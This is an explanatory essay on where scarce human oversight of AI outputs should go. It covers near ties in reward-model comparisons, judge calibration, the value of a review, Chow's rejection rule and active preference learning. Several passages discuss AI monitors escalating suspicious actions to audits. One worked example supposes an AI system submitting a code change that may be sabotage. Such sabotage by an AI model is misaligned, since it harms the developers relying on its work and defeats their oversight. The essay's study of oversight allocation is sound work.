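# Should scarce human oversight go mainly to cases evaluators can barely distinguish?

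## What makes two AI outputs hard to tell apart?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people judge what AI systems produce, such as a chatbot's answers or a software agent's code. Developers use these judgments to train systems, so that later outputs come closer to what people approved. They also use them to check particular outputs, accepting some, rejecting others and flagging a few for a closer look. Both uses involve far more output than people can read, so developers leave most of the judging to machine evaluators and save human attention for a small share of cases. One proposal is to choose the cases where the evaluator, whether a person or a machine, can barely tell which of two outputs is better.

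### From comparisons to scores

Training on human judgments usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name. In a pairwise comparison, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single score, higher for answers people would tend to pick. They then train the language model to raise that score. People supply only the choices between answers, so the reward model's errors about those choices pass into the language model.

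*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, treats the reward model used in training and the monitor that watches a deployed system as the same kind of component. Each is an AI judge used in place of more resource-intensive oversight. When the judge flags a suspicious action during deployment, the flag can trigger a detailed audit, replace the action with a safer one or, in rare cases, shut the system down.

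To get from picks to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce picks. The usual one is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores rA and rB, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

and fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, the formula gives 0.73, and A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Raise B's score to 1.4 and A's chance falls to 0.525. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference enters the formula.

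That second case is a near tie, a comparison in which the evaluator gives each output close to a one-half chance of being better. There is no natural cut-off, but a band from 0.45 to 0.55 would include all pairs whose scores are within about 0.2 of each other. A near tie describes the evaluator's probability, not the quality gap, which is the true difference in value between the outputs. A probability of 0.525 is compatible with a quality gap of almost any size.

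### Four causes of a near tie

Sometimes two outputs are equally good, as when one model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" and another with "It's Paris". How such a pair affects the training data depends on the annotator's rating scale. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert contrasts five-point scales that have "about the same" in the middle with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, which has no middle and forces annotators to choose a side. On the second kind of scale, a tie is recorded as a random preference. People also disagree about whether a pair is tied at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), human annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of the cases where two annotators differed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they mostly picked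 the same one.

Near ties can also come from a noisy judge. In an experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6%, not far from chance, when they had first called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but because of this result the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. A language model's scores can also vary from one query to the next, and *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) addresses how to divide a fixed number of queries among the items given that variation.

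Noise in a judge's choices moves the probability of picking the better output toward 0.5. If a judge's picks follow the Bradley–Terry formula but the judge is ten times noisier than usual, a quality gap counts for only a tenth of its size. This judge picks the better output with probability 0.525 when the gap is 1, the same probability as a judge with the usual noise when the gap is 0.1. Someone who sees only the 0.525 can't tell whether the outputs are close in quality or the judge is noisy.

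In other pairs the difference is large, but the judge lacks the skill to see it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The same thing happens with AI judges. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared JEV, a very cheap judge that returns probabilities and no text, with OpenAI's GPT-6. JEV came within three percentage points of GPT-6 where a judge could reach a verdict just by reading the text. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work the answer out. JEV's confidence was a fairly good guide to where it could match GPT-6. On the items where JEV was at least 90% confident, the two judges were almost level, at 94.7% and 94.4%.

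Finally, people may want different things. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, consider two replies to the question "How can I get to campus?" One offers walking and the bus and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in a dozen words or fewer. If completeness has most of the weight, the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30; if brevity does, the second wins by the same margin. The scoring guide names the criteria but not their weights, so it supports neither verdict. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points to a growing literature that treats such disagreement as a legitimate difference in values, whereas standard reward-model fitting treats it as error around one true answer. Such a near tie need not feel close to anyone. If half of a population would pick A 95 times in 100 and the other half would pick B just as often, the pooled probability of picking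 A is exactly 0.5.

### What more information can remove

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric when it would remain even if the knowledge were complete. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, turn the distinction into a formula for how much a question to a person is worth:

information gained = uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known

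The second term is the aleatoric part, and subtracting it leaves the epistemic part. Two near ties can have the same total uncertainty but divide it very differently between these parts. When someone compares an output with an exact copy of itself, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is one bit. Knowing the true reward would not reduce that uncertainty, so the model learns nothing from the answer. Now suppose a reward model gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one on which people pick A 95% of the time and one on which they pick B 95% of the time. The probability is again 0.5, but knowing the true reward would cut the uncertainty to about 0.29 bits, so the expected information gain from asking is about 0.71 bits. The slides say the model should be uncertain while the "human can give a clear answer".

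When two outputs are equally good, more information can only confirm that they are equal. Noise is aleatoric in any single verdict, but averaging repeated verdicts still shows which output the judge tends to prefer. It doesn't show whether that preference is right. Shah and colleagues mention a known bias of reward models towards longer answers, and a judge with that bias would repeat it in every vote. A difference in quality that the judge lacks the skill to detect is clearly epistemic, because the answer exists and a stronger judge or a test run can find it, though asking the same judge nine more times probably won't.

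Conflicting preferences fit the scheme least well. Polling more people measures the split more exactly but doesn't resolve it. Resolving it requires deciding whose preference counts, or how much brevity is worth against completeness, and studying the two replies cannot settle either question. Pan and colleagues similarly argue that better reasoning helps a machine judge follow a rule but cannot supply a trade-off that the rule omits. A reviewer who receives near ties without knowing their cause will therefore spend some time on pairs that no review could settle.

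### Calibration and discrimination

Any rule that sends near ties to people relies on the evaluator's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own verdict being right. In a pairwise comparison, a near tie is a verdict with confidence barely above 50%. For a reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula gives this probability. Researchers can ask a language model for its confidence directly or estimate it from repeated answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid answers that agreed with the majority as its confidence.

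Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good a confidence score is. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of correct verdicts. If it is perfect, verdicts given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Its common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

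A judge that is right in 70 comparisons out of 100 and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so choosing cases for review by its confidence is no better than choosing at random. A judge that reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong is very poorly calibrated but has an AUROC of 1.

This matters because calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. Developers can rescale an overconfident judge's numbers to match its record, but if the rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, the least confident tenth will contain the same cases as before. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across a set of safety-related judging tasks, rescaling lowered the overall calibration error without necessarily making errors easier to spot. The AUROC of stated confidence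 was 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini, so even with Sonnet, when a wrong verdict was paired with a right one, the wrong one ranked higher about a quarter of the time. Agreement within committees of human raters was a weaker signal, at 0.64. Discrimination also varies with the material. For JEV, Li and colleagues measured 0.84 when the two answers were similar in style and 0.76 when the wrong answer was written more elaborately.

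### The case for concentrating on near ties

If an evaluator is well calibrated and a human reviewer is always right, reviewing 100 verdicts with 99% confidence would overturn about one, compared with about 45 for verdicts with 55% confidence. Reviewing obvious cases would therefore waste nearly all of the effort.

Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, make this argument most explicitly, though about papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. They argue that an extra review seldom changes the decision on a clearly strong or clearly weak paper. They propose having a language model rank the submissions in advance and giving a fourth reviewer to those near the acceptance line, while the rest keep three. They estimate that with 30,000 submissions and 9,000 spare reviews, this policy would improve only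 about 24 more decisions than random allocation would, partly because just 41% of the papers the model placed near the line belonged there, compared with 30% by chance.

For training data, the Stanford slides reach a similar conclusion from statistics: "Measure where uncertainty is highest." In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one comparison carries about the scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that output A beats output B. This equals 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the first comparison carries about 25 times as much information as the second if the pairs are otherwise alike.

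The argument gets stronger as AI improves, because more pairs will consist of two outputs that both look good. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts comparing research systems agreed with one another less when the systems were close in quality, and substantially more when they compared only a strong, a middling and a weak one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that the scores of reward models and language-model judges also correlate less well with human ratings among responses of similar quality. Some of that drop is statistical, since any fixed amount of error lowers a correlation more when the true values span a narrow range, but machine scores are still least informative for these responses.

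How subtle a difference overseers can detect depends on the labour available as well as their skill. The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could eventually understand most AI actions if they spent long enough on them, and that the practical limit is how much labour a project can devote to each one. If so, devoting the same labour to every case gives easy cases more scrutiny than they need and hard cases too little.

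Existing proposals for AI oversight already tend to direct extra scrutiny to uncertain cases. Jain and colleagues gave people the items on which their AI rater had low confidence, and Li and colleagues passed JEV's uncertain verdicts to a stronger machine judge. Shah and colleagues would have a cheap monitor escalate "the most suspicious or unclear cases". This rule is broader than focusing on near ties, because a case can be suspicious without being close. They would also reserve effort for actions that are both consequential and opaque.

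Is a correction worth much when the two outputs hardly differ in value? Can a person settle the pairs that the evaluator can't tell apart, and how long would that take? And what happens to the evaluator's confident mistakes, which no one would review under such a rule?

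## How much is gained by settling a close comparison?

When two options are almost equally good, it is hard to choose between them, but people lose little by picking the worse one. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky called this Fredkin's paradox, after the physicist Edward Fredkin. Someone who works on every choice until it feels settled will spend the most effort on the choices that matter least. Minsky thought this was one reason people fall back on habit or taste when the reasons on each side balance. The paradox is also an objection to spending scarce human attention on near ties.

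### The cost and the gain

Suppose the quality gap between two outputs is Δ, and each judgment of the pair measures that gap with a random error whose standard deviation is σ. The average of n judgments has a smaller error, with standard deviation σ/√n. For the average to favour the better output 95% of the time, Δ must be about 1.64 times that error, which gives

judgments needed ≈ 2.7 × (σ/Δ)²

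Someone who picks at random chooses the worse output half the time, for an expected loss of 0.5Δ. At 95% reliability the expected loss is 0.05Δ, so all those judgments together gain 0.45Δ. Dividing the gain by the number of judgments gives

gain per judgment ≈ 0.17 × Δ³/σ²

Halving the gap quadruples the work and halves the gain, so each judgment achieves an eighth as much. With σ set to 1, the figures are:

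| Quality gap Δ | Judgments needed | Total gain | Gain per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 0.23 | 0.021 |
| 0.25 | 43 | 0.11 | 0.0026 |
| 0.1 | 271 | 0.045 | 0.00017 |

The (σ/Δ)² term is a standard result in statistics. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) compares two ways of testing which of two noisy quantities is larger when the tester already knows the size of the gap. A test that fixes the number of observations in advance needs about 8(σ/Δ)² × log(1/δ) of them, where δ is the error rate the tester will accept. A test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs about a quarter as many on average. With either test, halving the gap quadruples the number of observations needed. If the noise is normally distributed and the size of the gap is unknown, the saving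 from stopping early disappears as the accepted error rate approaches zero.

The eightfold drop applies when reviewers keep judging a pair until they reach a set reliability. If each pair gets only one judgment, the gain is about 0.4 × Δ²/σ when the gap Δ is small, so halving the gap cuts the gain to a quarter.

Weighting each correction by the value it recovers changes the simplest argument for reviewing near ties, which counts the verdicts a perfect reviewer would overturn: about 45 in 100 at 55% confidence, against one in 100 at 99%. Suppose the machine is a reward model whose scores measure value. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 55% confidence corresponds to a score gap of 0.2, and 99% to a gap of 4.6. The 45 corrections are then worth about 9 in total and the single correction about 4.6, so the advantage of reviewing near ties falls from 45 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The best pairs to review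 are between these extremes. For a score gap of Δ, the expected loss from leaving a verdict to the machine is Δ/(1 + exp(Δ)), which peaks at a gap of about 1.28, where the machine is 78% confident. A hundred reviews at that gap would recover about 28.

### Close in value or close in evidence

All of this assumes that a pair is hard to judge because the outputs are nearly equal in value. But the evidence can also be evenly balanced when a great deal is at stake. For example, a reviewer who has read a code change written by an AI system might think it equally likely to be sabotage or honest work, even though the two differ greatly in value.

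Suppose that accepting sabotage would cause a loss of 100 and blocking an honest change that the company needs would cause a loss of 40. At even odds, accepting has an expected loss of 50 and blocking an expected loss of 20, so the reviewer should block. An investigation that settled the question would remove that expected loss of 20. For a reviewer comparing two chatbot answers at even odds, with a quality gap of 0.1, settling the question would remove an expected loss of 0.05. The first reviewer therefore gains 400 times as much from an answer, though both are equally uncertain.

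Decision theorists call this saving the value of information. It is the expected loss of the best choice available now, minus the expected loss after learning more. If nothing the reviewer could learn would change the choice, the value is zero. Information gain is a different measure because it counts one bit of information about sabotage the same as one bit about phrasing.

The gain from settling a comparison also doesn't always peak at even odds of sabotage. Suppose blocking an honest change means a loss of only 1, because the change can wait until tomorrow. Blocking at even odds then has an expected loss of 0.5, and no investigation can save more than that. The saving is largest when accepting and blocking have equal expected losses, which here happens when the probability of sabotage is about 1%. When one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, the choice between accepting and blocking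 can be closest when the evaluator is nearly sure whether the change is honest.

*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) formalises the difference between the two kinds of closeness. In its model, a person chooses between two options while receiving a stream of noisy evidence about them, and each unit of time spent deciding reduces the person's payoff by the same amount. In one variant, the person knows that one option is better by a fixed amount but not which one. The best policy is to wait until the evidence favours one side by a set margin, which stays the same however long the person has waited. If the evidence is still balanced after an hour, the person treats the balance as noise and is in the same position as at the start.

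In the other variant, the person doesn't know the size of the difference either. Evidence that stays balanced for a long time then suggests that the options are nearly equal, so the person should be willing to stop at a smaller lead as time passes. Under Fudenberg and colleagues' approximate formula, with the settings from their simulations, the person stops after 4 units of time if one option looks better by at least 0.4, and after 9 units if it looks better by at least 0.1. Fredkin's objection holds in this variant because lack of progress is evidence that little is at stake, but the sabotage case belongs to the first variant.

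The type of case can help a reviewer tell which situation applies. Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to spend longer choosing between two apartments than between two lunches, even when the difference in value is the same, because apartments vary more in value and the difference could have been large. By the same reasoning, a near tie between two database migrations deserves more scrutiny than one between two birthday poems.

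### The value of one review

Suppose a machine has given a yes-or-no verdict and a person could replace it. Let L be the loss if the final verdict is wrong, m the machine's chance of being right on this case, h the reviewer's chance of being right on it, and c the cost of the review. Without a review the expected loss is L(1 − m). With one it is L(1 − h), plus c. Subtracting the second from the first gives

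value of a review = L × (h − m) − c

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved the corresponding rule for a cheap model that can pass cases to an expensive one. If an error counts as a loss of 1, passing a case on is worthwhile exactly when the expensive model's accuracy on it exceeds the cheap model's by more than the cost of passing it on. They point out that earlier work on deferring to experts uses nearly the same rule.

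Some invented cases show how little the machine's uncertainty settles by itself:

| Case | Loss if wrong | Machine right | Reviewer right | Cost of review | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer notices what the machine missed | $200 | 55% | 75% | $15 | $25 |
| Neither can tell | $200 | 55% | 55% | $15 | −$15 |
| Reviewer is worse than the machine | $200 | 70% | 60% | $15 | −$35 |
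| Outputs nearly equal in value | $5 | 55% | 95% | $15 | −$13 |
| Machine fairly sure, error expensive | $2,000 | 90% | 99% | $15 | $165 |

The machine's confidence is lowest in three of these cases, and only one of the three is worth reviewing. The most valuable verdict to review is one the machine gave with 90% confidence.

When the reviewer is less accurate than the machine, the review has negative value even if it is free, because the reviewer's verdict replaces the machine's. A procedure that weighed both verdicts could still gain from a less accurate reviewer who made different mistakes.

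Developers can often estimate m from the machine's confidence, but h is harder to know. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence alone is enough if ranking cases by the machine's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second judge. This happens, for example, when the second judge is equally accurate on every case.

They also describe situations in which the two orders differ. If the second judge is a specialist, the machine's least confident cases may lie outside the specialty, where the specialist does even worse. If some of the labels are random, both judges are at chance on those cases, and a rule based on confidence keeps requesting second opinions that add nothing. Near ties that come from conflicting preferences pose a similar problem, because a human reviewer may have no better claim to the right answer than the machine. In their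 experiments, a small model trained to predict the benefit of passing a case on did significantly better than confidence in such settings.

Estimating L, h and m also takes effort, as does deciding how much effort to put into those estimates, and so on without end. A result from Jitkrittum and colleagues partly solves this problem. They show that the loss from sending a case to the wrong judge equals the gap between the judges' difference in accuracy and the cost of review. Misrouting a case that was barely worth reviewing, or barely not, therefore makes almost no difference, so rough estimates are good enough for borderline cases. This is Fredkin's observation applied to the decision about whether to review.

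### Chow's rule

The best-known rule for when a machine should decline to answer is much older. C. K. Chow, a researcher at IBM, analysed it in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow's machine computes a probability for each possible answer. It gives the most probable answer if that probability is at least 1 − t and otherwise rejects the case, sending it for "rescan or manual inspection". The threshold depends on three costs:

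t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 2 for a rejection and 10 for an error, then t is 0.2 and the machine should answer only when its answer has at least an 80% chance of being correct. The machine doesn't need exact probabilities for this. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same threshold to illustrate that the difference between 0.88 and 0.96 doesn't matter, as long as the machine can determine that the probability is above 0.8.

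Chow's rule rejects the fewest cases of any rule with the same error rate. It is still the usual definition of optimal rejection, for example in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025).

Chow also worked out how many errors each rejection prevents. With two possible answers, the machine would get half of the most uncertain cases right if it answered them. Rejecting two cases therefore prevents at most one error on average, and rejecting less uncertain cases prevents fewer. If a rejection is more than half as bad as an error, the machine should never reject anything.

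Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking any answers. This works only if the machine's probabilities are right. In a 1972 paper in the same collection, Fukunaga and Kessell found that the calculation underestimated the true error rate when the probabilities came from a model fitted to limited data.

Chow's rule assumes that all errors cost the same and that all rejections cost the same. The first assumption excludes Fredkin's paradox, because it makes confusing two nearly equal outputs as bad as accepting sabotage. The second is an assumption about the person who takes over. The cost of a rejection has to cover both the reviewer's time and any mistakes the reviewer makes, so in the notation above it equals c + L(1 − h). Putting this into Chow's rule gives

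hand the case over when m < h − c/L

which is the same condition as a positive value of review. A single confidence threshold is therefore right only if h, c and L are the same for every case, or happen to vary in ways that cancel out. Chow's person can be fallible, but must be equally fallible everywhere.

Suppose an error costs $100 and a review costs $5. If the reviewer is right 98% of the time on factual claims, the machine should hand over any claim where its answer has less than a 93% chance of being right. If the reviewer can only guess which of two essays is better, the threshold falls to 45%. The machine's preferred answer out of two always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so it should never hand over an essay comparison. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule with a separate rejection cost for each case, which could reflect this difference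 in reviewer accuracy, but someone still has to supply those costs.

### Close competitors and tolerances

Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied the related problem of finding the best of several options when each observation is noisy. Machine-learning researchers call it best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines with unknown payouts. The usual measure of difficulty is the sum of 1/Δ² over all the options, where Δ is an option's distance from the best or, for the best option itself, its lead over the runner-up. For four candidate answers with true values of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the terms are 100, 100, 4 and 4, so the top two account for 96% of the difficulty.

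Good procedures give more observations to closer rivals. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) proves that the optimal allocation gives a closer rival at least as large a share as a more distant one, and gives every option some share. Engineers who compare designs by simulation use a similar method, optimal computing budget allocation, which gives each rival a number of runs proportional to (σ/Δ)², where σ is the standard deviation of the rival's results and Δ is the gap between its mean and the best design's.

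These methods seem to support concentrating on near ties because they count all mistakes equally. Their goal is to name the best option with high probability, so if the best answer is worth 1, choosing one worth 0.9 is as much a failure as choosing one worth 0.5. If the goal were to lose as little value as possible, the first mistake would lose 0.1 and the second 0.5. The argument from overturned verdicts has the same weakness, since it also counts mistakes without weighing them.

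A common remedy is to ignore differences below a chosen size. In the 1950s the statistician Robert Bechhofer introduced the "indifference zone". The experimenter chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and asks for a guarantee only when the true difference is at least that large. The version in best-arm identification accepts any option within a tolerance ε of the best. Kaufmann and colleagues note that some relaxation of this kind is necessary when the top options are exactly tied, because no number of observations can then identify a single best one.

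Setting a tolerance limits the number of judgments needed. In the first table, a gap of 0.1 needed 271 judgments, and the number grows without limit as the gap shrinks. With a tolerance of 0.2, about 68 judgments are enough for any pair. If the true gap is 0.2 or more, the developer will identify the better output at least 95% of the time, and if it is smaller, either choice is acceptable. With a tolerance of 0.5, the developer needs only about 11 judgments.

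Choosing a tolerance means deciding how much lost value is acceptable. This suits pairs of chatbot answers much better than the code change, because using a tolerance wide enough to excuse a mistake about the code change would mean treating the acceptance of sabotage as harmless.

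## Does a reward model learn more from close comparisons?

A close comparison can be useful for training a reward model even when the choice itself matters little. If two birthday poems are nearly equal, picking the better one gains almost nothing for that pair. But a reward model fitted to the choice also adjusts the weight it gives to, say, humour, which affects its scores for every later poem, including pairs that differ a great deal. When the aim is to train a reward model, which comparisons people should make therefore depends on how much each choice reveals about the model's weights, and Fredkin's paradox doesn't settle that.

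### Uncertainty sampling

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, a model's current predictions determine which examples people label next. The most common rule is uncertainty sampling, which David Lewis and William Gale introduced in the mid-1990s for programs that sort texts into categories. The program starts with a few labelled texts and estimates the probability that each unlabelled text belongs to a category. People label the texts with probabilities closest to 0.5, retrain the program, and repeat the process. These labels show where the boundary between categories should lie. The program would have classified most of the other texts correctly without more labels.

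For a reward model, each example is a pair of outputs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, state the rule as choosing the pair whose estimated scores are closest. This rule ranks all exact ties equally, but in the Bradley–Terry model some ties are far more informative than others.

### The information in one comparison

Suppose a reward model represents each output as a list of numbers, its features, and scores the output with a weighted sum of them. Let θ be the list of weights, and let z be the features of output A minus those of output B. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the score gap, θ·z, into p, the chance that a person picks A.

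Let y be 1 if the person picks A and 0 if they pick B. Fitting the model means maximising the log-likelihood, to which this comparison contributes y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). The first derivative of that expression with respect to the weights is (y − p)z. The second derivative is −p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where zzᵀ is the table of products of every two entries in z. Fisher information is the expected value of the second derivative with its sign reversed:

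Fisher information of one comparison = p(1 − p) zzᵀ

The more of it the comparisons carry in total, the smaller the error in the estimated weights. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.5, which is the usual argument for near ties. The other factor depends on how different the outputs are. Measured along the direction of z, it equals the squared length of z, which gives these figures:

| Comparison | p | Length of z | Information |
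|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike outputs, tied | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Unlike outputs, clear favourite | 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Unlike outputs, near certainty | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| Near-copies, tied | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |

A tie between near-copies carries a hundredth of the information in a tie between unlike outputs. It also carries less information than a comparison of unlike outputs whose result is 99% certain. For example, if people like a thorough answer and a terse one equally well, a reward model can learn how they weigh thoroughness against brevity, but it learns almost nothing from comparing two versions of the terse answer that differ only in punctuation.

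When the outputs differ in only one feature, a closer pair always has a shorter z. If that feature has a weight of 1, the information is p(1 − p)Δ², where Δ is the score gap. This is about 0.01 at a gap of 0.2, where p is 0.55, and peaks at about 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, where p is 0.92. The best comparisons for measuring a single weight therefore have a clear favourite that loses about 8% of the time.

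Repeating the same kind of question also brings diminishing returns. The Stanford slides give the benefit of adding a comparison as

benefit = log(1 + p(1 − p) zᵀΣz)

where Σ describes the model's remaining uncertainty about the weights. Suppose each weight starts with a variance of 1. A first tied comparison between outputs that differ by one unit of humour has a benefit of 0.22. After ten of these, an eleventh has a benefit of only 0.07. A first comparison between outputs that differ by one unit of accuracy has a benefit of 0.09, even if the model is already 90% sure which one people will pick. Statisticians call the rule that maximises this benefit D-optimal design.

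### Choosing pairs to train a reward model

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared two versions of D-optimal design with six other rules for selecting pairs to label, including uncertainty sampling, random choice and picking the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. They used prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, answers from three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and existing reward models in place of human annotators. In each round they drew 500 prompts, used each rule to select 125 to 1,000 pairs for labelling, and retrained a small reward model on all the labels so far. The reward models trained with the two D-optimal rules ranked new answers most accurately and gave steadier results than the others.

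The researchers then allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts, which helped every rule, and uncertainty sampling most. A possible reason, based on the Fisher formula, is that answers to different prompts usually differ in more features, so a near tie between them has a longer z. *Active Reward Modeling*, the conference version of the work, recommends pairs that are not "too obvious or too subtle". However, a person may find it meaningless to compare a recipe with tax advice, even though a reward model can easily score one against the other.

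Zhao and Jun make a stronger case for near ties, partly because they set a different goal: to name the preferred output correctly in every pair of a fixed collection. By that standard, a mistake about a tiny gap counts as much as a mistake about a large one. Their practical rule picks the pair with the greatest

remaining uncertainty = margin of error of the score gap − size of the estimated score gap

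Suppose there are three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Uncertainty sampling would pick B. A rule that looks only for the largest margin of error would pick A, although the winner there is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule picks C, and they prove that it can need far fewer labels. With 100 unrelated features, 99 with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 0.1, spreading labels almost evenly takes on the order of 10,000 labels to get the sign of every weight right. Their rule takes on the order of 200, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

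They also tested the rule on human choices from Anthropic's dataset, training only the final scoring layer on top of a small Gemma 2 model and adding 50 labels at a time. The model predicted held-out choices more accurately when trained on pairs selected by the rule than on pairs selected by any of the five alternatives. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first and nearly caught up later, probably because a model trained on few labels estimates poorly which pairs are close. D-optimal design started well and then levelled off.

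Uncertainty sampling did much worse on an artificial problem with 100 pairs. Sixty were easy pairs, with a z of length 1 and fairly large score gaps. The other forty were close pairs, with a z of length 0.15 and gaps below 0.1, and nearly all the variation among them lay in a single plane. By the Fisher formula, a label for an easy pair carries 35 to 40 times as much information as a label for a close one, but uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the close pairs. Even after 20,000 labels, it had established the winner with confidence in fewer pairs than any other rule, including random choice, because it had hardly explored the directions in which the easy pairs differed.

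### Training the language model itself

An accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model. Many experiments skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, or DPO. This method trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference copy from before training. The change in probability serves as an implicit reward, and the gap between two answers is

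implicit reward gap = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

where π(A) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer A, π₀(A) is the reference copy's probability, and β is a scaling constant. If the gap is zero, training has left the odds between the two answers unchanged. That can happen because the answers are equally good or because the model hasn't yet learned the difference.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, used this gap to choose pairs before labelling them. They first trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 labelled examples and had it write eight answers to each of 20,000 new instructions. They then compared three ways of choosing one of the 28 possible pairs for each instruction: taking the pair with the smallest implicit gap, taking the pair with the largest, or picking at random. A separate reward model supplied the labels. Models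 trained on the smallest gaps won more often against GPT-4's answers than models trained on random pairs, and training on the largest gaps gave the worst results.

A second version of the experiment ranked pairs by gap across the whole collection. After the researchers had trained the model on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps, adding the remaining 5,000 made it worse, but adding the 5,000 smallest-gap pairs after training on the largest made it much better. However, the language model's implicit rewards agreed with the labels only about 54% to 55% of the time on the small-gap pairs and 61% to 63% on the large-gap pairs. So a small gap in this experiment was a sign of something the model hadn't learned, and only weak evidence that the answers were close in quality.

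Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found an advantage for large gaps. They collected answers from 30 open models to about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. A group of small reward models estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. Different rules then chose one pair per prompt, and for most rules a language-model judge supplied the label. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, once as a chatbot with DPO and once as a reward model. The table gives the gains over the untrained starting point on the chatbot and reward-model benchmarks:

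| Pair chosen for each prompt | Chatbot gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large and small model from one family | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The last two rules come from the delta learning hypothesis, which Scott Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. It holds that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for training than the quality of either. Under the simpler rule, developers pair an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assume that the large model's answer is better, so they need no labels. This gave the best chatbot but by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of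 variety in the data. Under their own rule, the largest plausible gap, the judge instead compares the two answers whose quality could differ most, given the current uncertainty. With this rule or a similar one, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs produced a better chatbot than 60,000 random pairs. The reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match the score from the full original dataset.

DPO may benefit from large gaps in quality between answers because it teaches a model to move away from the rejected answer. If both answers are excellent, the model is partly trained to avoid an excellent answer. Some of the effect is specific to DPO. With two other training methods, random pairs and pairs of likely best answers did much better than they had with DPO, though only with large datasets.

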